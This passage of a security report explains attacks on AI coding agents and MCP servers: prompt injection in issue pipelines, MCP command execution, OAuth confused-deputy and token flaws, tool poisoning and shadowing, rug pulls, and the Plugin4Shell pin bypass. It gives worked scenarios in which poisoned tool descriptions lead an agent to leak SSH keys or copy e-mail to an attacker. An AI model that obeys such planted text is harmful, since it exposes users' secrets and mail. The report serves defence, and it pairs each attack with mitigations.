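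The vendors' repositories are also unusual because they are public and popular, which gives their maintainers a strong reason to automate sorting issues from strangers. A private project whose issues come only from employees is less exposed, although an employee may paste in a customer's message. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the Novee findings came out. Most of the evidence comes from firms that sell security products or services, but the vendors' fixes confirm that many of the flaws were real.

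### Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent

Many of these repairs closed one route to a secret and left the secret on the machine. Microsoft recommends a more general rule, the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that labels public issues has to read untrusted input, so the web shop could divide the job like this:

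1. The agent reads the issue on a machine that holds no secrets. Its GitHub token can only read this one public project. A proxy on another machine holds the model's API key and adds it to each request.
2. The agent returns a label, and ordinary code rejects anything that isn't on a fixed list.
3. A separate job applies the label. It has permission to edit issues, but it runs no model and takes no files or cache from the agent's machine.

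An attacker who misleads this agent can get an issue labeled "billing" instead of "bug", but can't obtain the publishing token, because the agent can't reach anything that contains it.

Restricting only the agent's output would not be enough. With ten possible labels, each issue can reveal about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of the information available to the agent. A random 100-character key from a 64-character alphabet contains 600 bits, so an attacker could extract it with about 180 issues. This would be slow and conspicuous, but an attacker could automate it.

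Secrets must also be kept off the whole machine, as Google's parent process showed, and any credentials that can be used to request them need the same protection. In RyotaK's attack, the most valuable items in the environment were temporary credentials that let the workflow prove its identity. Anyone who held them could exchange them with Anthropic's server for a token with write access, so a workflow may be vulnerable even if it stores no password.

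Read-only tokens prevent an agent from changing code, but they don't keep information private. Microsoft points to GitHub's Agentic Workflows as a model for isolating untrusted text from the components that act on it. But *GitLost*, by Levi of Noma, another firm that sells security for AI agents, describes how an issue in a public repository led that product to disclose data from the same organization's private repositories. A separate step for writing doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can read a private project and publish its answer, so the token should give access only to information that the workflow may reveal.

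An agent that fixes bugs has to return code, so its output can't be limited to a list of labels, but it can hand over its changes as a file, which a separate job turns into a pull request. A person then has to review the code and may miss something, as the attacker who targeted the documentation site evidently hoped. The tests for that code should also run without publishing credentials, because the code may be malicious even if the agent's machine held no secrets. Another machine should build and publish the release only after approval, and it should not reuse the agent's cache. Keeping the cache separate would have blocked the route that Worty and Madder took to the Codex package.

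## How MCP starts local programs and authorizes remote access

Most of the pipeline attacks needed a model to follow instructions in a stranger's text. With MCP, an outsider can sometimes gain the same access without misleading a model, because an MCP client starts programs on the user's machine and obtains tokens for the user's accounts elsewhere. The outsider only has to influence which program the client starts or who gets the token.

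### Starting a local server

Suppose the web shop writes a small MCP server for its own issue tracker. The developer adds an entry like this to the client's configuration:

```
{"command": "python", "args": ["issue_server.py"]}
```

The client runs this command much as if the developer had typed it in a terminal. The two programs then communicate through standard input and output (the stdio transport). A malicious web page can sometimes reach a server that listens on a local network port, but it can't write to another program's standard input. MCP's official security guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers.

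The client runs a command without first checking that it will start an MCP server, then waits for a valid reply. As OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out, a command that does something else produces an error, but only after it has run. If the command deletes a folder, the folder is gone by the time the client reports the error.

Starting a local program from an MCP configuration entry is ordinary if whoever writes the entry is already allowed to run programs on that machine, but it becomes remote code execution if an outsider can write the entry.

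| Who can write the configuration | What starting the program amounts to |
|---|---|
| The developer, on their own machine | Ordinary program launching |
| The author of a project that the developer has opened | Code execution by that author, unless the developer knowingly approves the command |
| An agent that follows instructions on a web page | Remote code execution by the page's author |
| Any visitor to a web application | Remote code execution on the application's server |

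The flaws in project settings and in Kiro belong to the middle rows. Most of the cases that OX Security found belong to the last row. OX Security sells software for finding such weaknesses.

One was LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM. Its settings page lets users add MCP servers, including local ones, and its server gives a session token to anyone who requests one, so a visitor could enter a command without logging in and LangFlow would run it. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. That access matters more there than on a laptop, where the visitor and the owner are usually the same person.

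Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only remote MCP servers on its web page, but the code behind the page still accepted stdio. The researchers changed the connection type to stdio in a request from their browser, which let them run commands on Letta's production servers. Letta has since fixed its hosted service.

### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026 OX Security presented these cases as a flaw in MCP itself. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries most MCP software is built on, run any command they receive. It reports that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms, lists ten CVEs, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable.

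The six platforms are the strongest evidence, because the researchers showed that the attack worked there against services with real users. The CVE list is also useful, though it mistakenly shows the same number for two products, Bisheng and Jaaz. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* corrects this error and lists twelve CVEs in twelve products. A few of these products require the attacker to log in first, though one of them, Bisheng, lets anyone register. All twelve CVEs are for products that use MCP, not for the protocol itself.

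The estimate of 200,000 is much weaker. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX found about 7,000 servers with stdio active on public addresses and extrapolated from them. That implies roughly 28 hidden installations for every visible one, and OX's summary gives no basis for the ratio. Even a perfect count of stdio installations would overstate the danger, because an installation is vulnerable only if an outsider can write its configuration. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, concludes that OX's headline is broader than its finding, which concerns launch commands from untrusted sources.

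OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behavior expected and said developers were responsible for sanitizing input. According to VentureBeat, "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on the record. Nine days after OX first contacted it in January, Anthropic added a warning to its security policy that developers should use stdio with caution.

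Several other organizations, including LangChain, NVIDIA and Amazon's AWS Labs, also rejected OX's reports. Some vendors replied that their products exist to run code, others that their library only transports messages or that commands run in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

Anthropic's position has a sound basis. Stdio is meant to start local programs, so in this view anyone who controls the configuration is entitled to start them. Most programming languages have a function that runs a command, and that function is not usually considered vulnerable just because a careless programmer can pass untrusted input to it.

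But an MCP configuration is easier to misuse than such a function, because it looks like a connection setting. A programmer who builds a "connect your tools" form may not realize that one of its fields can run any command on the server. OX complains that nothing in the SDK warns programmers of this. Twelve products had variants of this mistake, which suggests that a note in a security policy is not enough to prevent it.

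### What an allowlist would stop, and what it would break

OX suggested that the SDK accept only commands on an allowlist, or only servers whose start command is declared in a manifest. Failing that, the SDK could require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before it runs arbitrary commands. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* also lists signed manifests for marketplace servers among the suggestions.

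How much an allowlist would help depends on which programs it permits. Flowise and Upsonic, two products for building agents, had already limited MCP configurations to certain programs. OX got around this in one step by giving a permitted program an argument that made it run another command. The permitted programs included Python and tools that download and run packages. These programs are designed to run other code, so a list of program names that includes them blocks very little, but many legitimate MCP servers need them.

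A fixed list of complete commands, arguments included, would work much better.

| Situation | List of program names | List of complete commands |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor enters a command in a web form | Stops only simple attempts | Stops the attack |
| A visitor requests a hidden stdio option | Stops only simple attempts | Stops the attack |
| A misled agent edits the configuration | Stops only simple attempts | Stops the attack if the agent can't edit the list |
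| The user approves a malicious server | No protection | No protection |
| A developer starts a server they have just written | Usually works | Fails until the developer adds the server |

In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a reader who builds agent software objects that an attacker could move the malicious code into the server. That is true if the user installs a malicious server, but it doesn't apply to LangFlow's web form, because a visitor who can only choose among the operator's servers can't start their own code.

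One list for everybody would break MCP, as the last row of the table shows. No SDK could ship with an entry for the web shop's `issue_server.py`, so each application would have to supply its own list. This is easy for a hosted application, because the operator knows which servers it should run. Users of a coding agent constantly try new servers, so a prompt that shows the complete command is more practical there.

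A reasonable compromise would be for the SDK to refuse any command that the application hasn't listed, unless the application's developer explicitly turns this check off. OX's claim that one change would instantly protect every product is too optimistic, because each product would have to adopt the new version and list its allowed commands. Some developers would turn the check off, but they would then at least know that their form runs commands.

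The official guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" and makes clients responsible for the safeguards. A client that offers one-click installation of local servers MUST show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. It SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox. These rules would help a developer who installs a server from a web page, but they do little for an application like LangFlow, where the person who approves the command may be the attacker.

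### How a client gets access to a remote server

A remote server has to know on whose behalf a request comes, and MCP uses OAuth for this. If the web shop's tracker ran remotely, the login would go roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the tracker's MCP server, which refuses the request and names an authorization server, the service that handles logins.
2. The client opens the login page in the developer's browser. The request includes the client's identifier and a redirect address, where the client expects the answer.
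3. The developer logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests.

Someone might steal the code as it passes through the browser. A method called PKCE makes the code useless without a random secret that the client generates. The client sends only a hash of the secret in step 2, then sends the secret itself in step 5. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires every client to use PKCE and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

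The client also needs an identifier, and it can't arrange one in advance with thousands of servers. MCP long relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register with the authorization server and receive an identifier automatically, but an attacker's program can often register the same way.

### The confused deputy attack

Many remote MCP servers are proxies for an older service. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that such a server acts as an authorization server for MCP clients, but it connects to the older service as a single application with one fixed identifier, whichever client made the request.

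The official guidance shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the shop's developer uses a proxy to reach the company's code-hosting service:

1. The developer connects a legitimate client and approves the proxy on the hosting service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
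3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The developer clicks the link, and the proxy forwards the login to the hosting service under its usual identifier. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy issues a code for the attacker's client and sends the browser to the attacker's address with it.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the hosting service as the developer.

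PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's client started the login and has the secret. The proxy wrongly applied the developer's approval of the proxy to a client the developer had never heard of.

To defend against this attack, the proxy itself asks the user to approve each client separately before forwarding anything. Its consent page MUST name the client, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. The proxy MUST also record which clients each user has approved, and accept a redirect address only if it exactly matches the registered one.

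When the answer comes back, the proxy has to check that it belongs to the browser in which the user consented. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. GitHub skips its consent page for applications the user has already authorized, and FastMCP didn't properly check for consent when GitHub's answer arrived. GCVE adds that FastMCP then sent a valid code to the malicious client. Five months earlier, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) had reported a confused deputy flaw in the same framework.

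Security firms have found similar weaknesses in deployed services. Obsidian Security reports that MCP servers of several well-known organizations allowed account takeovers with one click from the victim. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* describes December 2026 findings by Salt Labs at three unnamed services, including a payments company.

Blanco (2026), in *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click*, cites a study from May in which 114 of 119 MCP servers with OAuth accepted any redirect address. An attacker could not necessarily take over accounts on all 114, because a proper consent page can still stop the attack if the user notices an unfamiliar address on it.

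Unlike a language model, a proxy can reliably check whose request it is serving. Ordinary code can therefore fix this flaw completely, although FastMCP's history shows that the fix is easy to get wrong.

### Tokens issued for another server

An MCP server often has to call another service. The easiest way is to forward the token it received from the client, which is called token passthrough. This is a mistake, and servers that make it usually also accept tokens without checking which server they were issued for.

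Suppose the developer also connects a weather server run by a dishonest operator. If the tracker accepts the token that the developer's client sent to the weather server, the operator can use that token to read the shop's issues. Forwarding tokens makes such abuse harder to trace, because the service that finally receives the token may record the wrong caller. It can also bypass limits that the MCP server was supposed to enforce.

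An MCP server MUST reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it MUST NOT pass a client's token on. To call another service, it has to obtain a separate token for that service. Clients MUST name the intended server when they request a token, though this helps only if the authorization server supports the feature.

Using an official SDK didn't guarantee that a server followed these rules. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that the TypeScript SDK accepted tokens issued for other services in versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0. The maintainers published a fix on 20 October 2026, but it takes effect only once the developer also changes a setting, presumably because the library can't determine which server a token should name. Fixing two of the other four flaws announced that day also required changes to the developer's own code or settings. Servers that use only stdio were unaffected.

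### Addresses that a malicious server supplies

During a login, the client fetches several addresses that the MCP server supplies directly or indirectly, such as the address of the authorization server. A malicious server can instead supply an address inside the client's own network, an attack called server-side request forgery. The client's request then comes from behind the firewall, so other machines on the network may accept it. On many cloud machines, one internal address returns the machine's credentials.

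Clients that run on a server MUST consider the risk and take appropriate measures, but the specific measures are only recommendations. Clients SHOULD require encrypted connections, block private network addresses, apply the same restrictions to redirects, and consider sending these requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. An attacker can make a domain name point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later, so the guidance suggests that the client keep using the address it checked.

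The rules are stricter for the login page that the client opens in a browser. The client MUST accept only web addresses and MUST NOT open them through a shell. Otherwise a remote server could put a command in the address and run it on the developer's machine.

### From no authorization rules to the July 2026 revision

MCP did not start out with these protections. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces how they arrived:

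| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No framework, so each developer decided what to do |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must say for which server they want a token |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer, and Dynamic Client Registration is on its way out |

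The issuer check defends against mix-up attacks. A client may use many authorization servers over time, and an attacker may run one of them. The attack tries to trick the client into sending the attacker's server a code issued by a legitimate one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code.

Under the July revision, the client records which authorization server it is about to use, and the response names the server that issued it in a field called `iss`. If the names differ, the client must not redeem the authorization code. However, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* says only that authorization servers SHOULD include the field, while clients MUST check it if it is present, so the check provides no protection when an honest authorization server leaves the field out.

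The same revision requires a client to store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes what could happen without this rule. The Python SDK got the login address from each MCP server and didn't always check it. A malicious server could supply the address of the attacker's login service, and the client would send its long-lived client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE secret there.

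In a test, Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, used the stolen values to get a valid token from the real service. If a person had to approve the login, they saw the genuine page. Programs that run unattended needed no approval, and the flaw's severity score for them is 7.5.

The corrected SDK versions shipped on 7 September, six weeks after the specification. For two login methods meant for unattended programs, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until" the developer also names the expected authorization server. One of the corrected versions issues a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

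The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, which identify a client by a web address where its maker publishes the client's name and redirect addresses. An authorization server can then accept only clients from domains it trusts, so it doesn't need to let clients register anonymously.

This works less well for programs on a developer's own machine, such as most coding agents. They usually receive the authorization code at a local address, and the document can't prove which local program is listening there. A malicious program could present a well-known agent's identifier, and the developer would see the familiar name on the consent page. Authorization servers must display the redirect address and should add a warning when it is local. Dynamic Client Registration will remain available for at least a year, so the older attacks still apply.

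### What the stateless design moves to server authors

Before July 2026, a remote server could open a session with a client and give it a session ID, which the client sent with every request. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the official Python SDK treated this ID as proof of identity. Anyone who learned or guessed a session ID could send messages in that session, whatever token they presented. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.1 and lists version 1.27.2 as the first with the fix.

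The revision removed sessions from the protocol, so any copy of a server can answer a request, and there is no session ID to steal. But many tasks still need state from earlier calls. If the agent builds up a search of the issue tracker over several calls, the server has to match each call to the right search. It therefore creates a state handle, such as a search number, and the model passes the handle back as an ordinary tool argument.

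In state handle hijacking, an attacker obtains someone else's handle and could use it to read or change that person's search if the server doesn't check who is calling. Servers MUST NOT accept a handle as proof of identity, and those that implement authorization MUST verify every request. They SHOULD also generate handles at random and store each one with the user named in the verified token, so that the server finds nothing if another user presents the handle.

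Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that handles appear in the model's input, where a prompt injection could read or replace them. Session IDs weren't exposed this way because the client kept them in a message header. Kale calls a stolen handle a valid credential, but that is true only if the server breaks the rule by not tying handles to users. Otherwise, an attacker would also need the victim's token to use the handle. An injection could still make the victim's own agent misuse the victim's handle, and identity checks can't detect that.

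Kale is right, more broadly, that the new design gives server authors more to do. An SDK could check a session's owner for every server built on it, as the corrected Python SDK does. Now each author has to decide what a handle refers to and who may use it, including for tasks that continue after the request ends. Servers must also label some results as public or private to indicate whether shared systems may store a copy. A mistaken "public" label could expose one user's data to another.

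Server authors also influence how much a token allows. The guidance recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when a tool needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions a request requires, the client requests every permission the server lists. If the server lists everything, its tokens will therefore tend to carry broad permissions, and a thief or a misled agent can use all of them.

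### Which rules are mandatory

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| A server accepts only tokens issued for it and never forwards them | MUST |
| A proxy asks for consent for each client | MUST |
| A client uses PKCE | MUST |
| A client keeps credentials for different authorization servers apart | MUST |
| A client checks the issuer when the answer names one | MUST |
| An authorization server names itself in the answer | SHOULD |
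| A server refuses to treat a state handle as proof of identity | MUST |
| A server ties each state handle to a user | SHOULD |
| A client blocks private network addresses during login | SHOULD |
| A client runs local servers in a sandbox | SHOULD |

Even a MUST has no effect on a server whose author ignores it, because the protocol can't inspect the server's code. MCP also doesn't require authorization. The guidance limits its rule about verifying requests to servers "that implement authorization", and Kale notes that the protocol requires no authentication by default. Many remote servers answer anyone who finds their address, which the specification allows.

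Accepting network connections without a valid token is reasonable for a server that only looks up public documentation, but dangerous for one that can change the web shop's customer records. The specification leaves the operator to distinguish between these cases. The SDKs would be safer if they required a valid token on every network connection unless the operator explicitly declared the server public.

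## Tool descriptions, silent changes and the supply of servers and plugins

A valid token shows that a developer may use an MCP server, but not that the server is trustworthy. The server's operator writes its tool descriptions and can later change them or the code behind the tools. Developers find many MCP servers and agent plugins in public catalogues that verify very little.

### Instructions in a tool description

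The model needs the tool descriptions to choose a tool, so it reads all of them before it makes any call. A malicious tool description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning.

According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, Invariant's demonstration used a tool that supposedly just added numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the developer's SSH key and MCP settings and send them to the server. A poisoned description is loaded in every session that uses the server, whereas an instruction in a bug report usually affects one task.

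Users rarely see the malicious instructions in a tool description. Some clients show descriptions on a settings page during setup but not when the agent calls a tool. The stolen data can also be hard to spot, because the agent sends it as an extra argument in the call, and some permission prompts display long arguments only if the user scrolls sideways.

### How one server can change the use of another

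Suppose the web shop's developer has connected the issue tracker and the company's e-mail, and now adds a small server that converts currencies. Its publisher is dishonest:

1. The converter's description contains a made-up company rule that all outgoing mail must be copied to a certain address.
2. The developer asks the agent to write to the customer who reported the login bug. The task has nothing to do with currencies.
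3. The model has read the descriptions of all the tools, so it adds the address when it calls the e-mail tool.
4. The e-mail server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and sends the message to both addresses.

The e-mail server worked correctly and the converter never ran, so neither server's logs would show the cause. This variant is called tool shadowing. The developer Simon Willison says such attacks work because language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

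MCP's separate clients don't help, because the harness combines the tools of all servers into one list. A word filter might also miss the false rule, since it reads like ordinary documentation. The shop could restrict the e-mail tool to known customers, or leave the converter out of sessions that can send mail. Either measure would work regardless of the tool's description, but the first is inconvenient when a new customer writes in.

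### Seven clients, four poisoned tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compares how seven applications handled poisoned tool descriptions in tests run in November 2025. One of the four tools tried to obtain private files, and another claimed priority over all other tools so that it could record their use. A third tried to create a link with a hidden destination, and the fourth tried to make the agent download and run a script.

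| Application | Private files | Recording other tools | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

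"Partial" means that the attack ran with some warning or limitation. A "safe" rating does not always reflect a defence. For example, Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because the researchers considered a text terminal unable to show a disguised link.

The paper recommends Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work and praises Cline's consistency, which is hard to reconcile with Cline running the remote script. But both Cline and Cursor ran it only after an explicit instruction, so this test provides less evidence about hidden text than the others do.

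It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the applications. Huang and colleagues write that every client except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their list of versions shows Cursor using a mix of default models, Langflow using Claude Opus 4, and Cline using a Grok model as well as Claude. The cleanest comparison is between Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked the theft of files, while Claude Code blocked it only partly. That suggests the application matters, but the paper gives one verdict per combination instead of a success rate, and a model may respond differently the next time.

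The more durable finding is that five of the seven applications passed descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked only in part. In most of the safe cases, the model refused to follow the malicious instructions. These attacks were crude, with capital letters and emphatic tags around the instructions, and adaptive attacks have overcome much stronger defences than a refusal. The tested versions are also old. Cursor 1.6 failed every test, but Cursor had reached version 3.0 by April 2026, so the table is not a ranking of current products.

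### Approved once, changed later

Even a user who reads every tool description carefully approves only what the server offers that day. The publisher can change almost anything afterwards, and an attack that exploits this is often called a rug pull.

| What changes | How the change arrives | What a client could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The server sends a new list of tools | Different text, if the client saved the old text |
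| Code of a local server | The package manager installs a new version | A new version number or file hash |
| Code of a remote server | The operator updates their own machine | Nothing, if the descriptions stay the same |
| Address of a remote server | The registry entry names another host | A different host, if the client compares them |

The case in the third row is the hardest to guard against. Red Hat (2026), in advice on Claude Code plugins, points out that a plugin may contain only the address of an MCP server. The server's operator can then change what it returns without changing the plugin's repository, so reviewers and automated tests have nothing to examine.

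The best-known real case involved a local server. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. An agent that used this version would leak the web shop's password-reset e-mails without any prompt injection, even though it called the right tool with the right arguments.

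Checking whether software works doesn't reveal this kind of theft. JetBrains, which makes code editors, describes malicious plugins that generated text or unit tests as advertised but also stole the developer's AI provider key when the developer entered it in the settings.

### How often registered servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the entire official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers with a total of 72,606 published versions. Of the servers, 8,900 had more than one version, which let Kraishan compare what they advertised over time.

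| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| A remote address moved to another host | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Any edit to a description qualifies, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had edited descriptions, so the 40.6% figure mostly reflects rewriting. The 370 servers that moved to another host are more interesting, because a hijacked server would look the same in the registry. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, which seems right, but argues that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

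After such a move, existing users' clients that saved the old address keep using it, while those that look up the name again connect to the new host without any notice from the protocol.

The registry doesn't record tool descriptions (none of the 72,606 version records contains one), so the data doesn't show the changes that matter most for tool poisoning. The percentages could greatly understate changed behavior, even if they overstate suspicious behavior.

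Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. A review at installation can therefore be out of date within a day.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Kraishan's explanation is that projects with careless release habits tend to be careless about security too. The association doesn't mean that the changes caused the flaws.

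### From 11.14% to 7.6%: how to read a scanner's result

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, for 31 text patterns that suggest a flaw. The scan found at least one high-severity problem in 1,599 servers (11.14%).

A pattern can match harmless code. To find out how often that happened, Kraishan drew 42 findings from each of seven categories and checked them by hand. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's precision. Multiplying the share of flagged servers by the precision gives a corrected estimate:

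| High-severity problem | Servers flagged | Real findings in the sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access with missing or weak protection | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Passing a caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Letting input become part of a command | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |

The corrected shares add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. This sum very slightly overstates the total because a few servers appear in more than one row. Applying the scanner's overall precision of 56% to the 11.14%, instead of correcting each row separately, would have given only 6.2%. That figure is too low because the sample contained the same number of findings from each of the seven categories, while in the registry one fairly reliable category accounts for most findings.

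The correction removes false alarms but does not account for flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and discovered a real problem in two of them, or 1.7%. The average repository in the scan had about 19 files, so the share of servers with a missed flaw could be much higher, although two cases are too few for a useful estimate. One person did all the labeling, which adds to the uncertainty.

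The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates that probably fewer than 0.03% of servers contain tool poisoning blatant enough for the scanner's patterns to catch. That limit is too low, because the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same calculation with 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%. The scanner also read only published source code, so it did not check the descriptions that live remote servers send.

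Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hasan and others that reached a very different result, reporting tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan warns about scanners that nobody has checked by hand, and such scanners may explain part of the gap, since a detector for suspicious instructions can easily mistake ordinary usage notes for an attack. On the present evidence, blatant poisoning is rare among published servers and careless network settings are common.

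Users can't rely on popularity to avoid bad projects. The number of GitHub stars a project had showed almost no correlation with its number of findings. The most popular tenth of projects had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5% before correction, but the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%, and the rates in between followed no clear order.

### Getting a malicious server listed

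OX Security, whose work on MCP start commands led to the dispute with Anthropic, also submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. This shows how easily a stranger can get a server listed, but not how well registries detect malware, because the server contained none. Ordinary package registries also accept almost anything, but developers may mistake a listing for a recommendation.

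Agents also load skills, which are bundles of written instructions and sometimes scripts for particular tasks. A malicious skill combines a prompt injection with a program. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports two measurements of the problem. Snyk, a security firm, found at least one critical issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined, while a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Snyk's figure is higher because it also counts non-malicious skills with exposed secrets and other flaws. Even 0.16% is a lot when anyone can install a skill in seconds. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the confirmed cases.

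### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A plugin can combine skills, hooks and MCP settings in one package. A marketplace lists the source from which the agent should fetch each plugin, usually a Git repository. To prevent the code from being swapped later, the marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the code that Git identifies by a 40-character hash of its contents. GitHub promised in its documentation that later changes to the repository would not affect a pinned installation in Copilot CLI.

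AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The attack works as follows:

1. A reviewer approves a plugin, and the marketplace records the hash of the approved commit.
2. An attacker gets control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing the maintainer's account.
3. The agent asks Git for the code under the recorded hash. Git can also interpret such a string as a name, and the repository's owner chooses what the names in it refer to. The attacker uses this to make Git supply different code.
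4. The agent installs that code without checking its hash and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

The agents requested a specific commit but did not check that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that computes which commit arrived and stops unless it matches the pin. Gemini CLI confused names at a slightly different step, but the same check would have caught the error.

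| Agent | State of the repair in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's release notes don't, so a company that reads them to decide which updates are urgent would have missed it. By 18 September the flaw had no CVE number and no vendor had published an advisory.

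AIR calls this a zero-click attack that affects millions of agents. It is zero-click for users who already have the plugin because, according to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. The claim about millions of agents needs qualification, because the attacker must control the repository of a plugin that the victim has installed, and AIR notes that GitHub rejects the kind of name the attack requires. Against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack therefore seems to work only with plugins hosted outside GitHub. AIR sells a vetted plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

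The firm reports that attackers could hijack 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories behind them. Pinning was meant to make such takeovers harmless.

### What signing, pinning and review can prove

| Measure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key published this exact file | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |
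| Pin with verification | The installed code is the code that someone chose | Whether that code was safe, and what it downloads or contacts later |
| Saved copy of tool descriptions | The descriptions match those the user approved | Whether the tools do what the descriptions promise |
| Registry review | A person or scanner found no problem in one version | Disguised attacks and every later version |

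**Signing** would have stopped tampering with postmark-mcp on its way to the user, but the malicious version came through the package's normal channel, and its publisher could have signed all sixteen versions. A signature can show that a package called "postmark" doesn't come from Postmark if the client displays the publisher's verified identity and the user checks it. Attackers who steal a project's publishing credentials, as they did from Cline, may also be able to produce a valid signature if the signing key is in the same pipeline.

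**Pinning with verification** would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp. It is the strongest of these measures for local code because the check is a calculation that doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. The pin must also cover the packages the server loads, or an attacker can change one of those instead. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the pin. For example, a team that pinned a server built on the Python SDK before September 2026 kept the flaw that could leak login credentials. The main burden of pinning is that somebody has to review each update.

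A client can pin only the parts of a remote server it can observe, such as its address and tool descriptions. Kraishan recommends that clients remember the host they first connected to and alert the user if it changes, and that the registry start recording tool descriptions so that clients can show the differences between versions. A new host should require fresh consent. These changes are sensible and easy to make, but they would not have exposed a remote version of postmark-mcp, which could have copied the mail while keeping the same address and descriptions.

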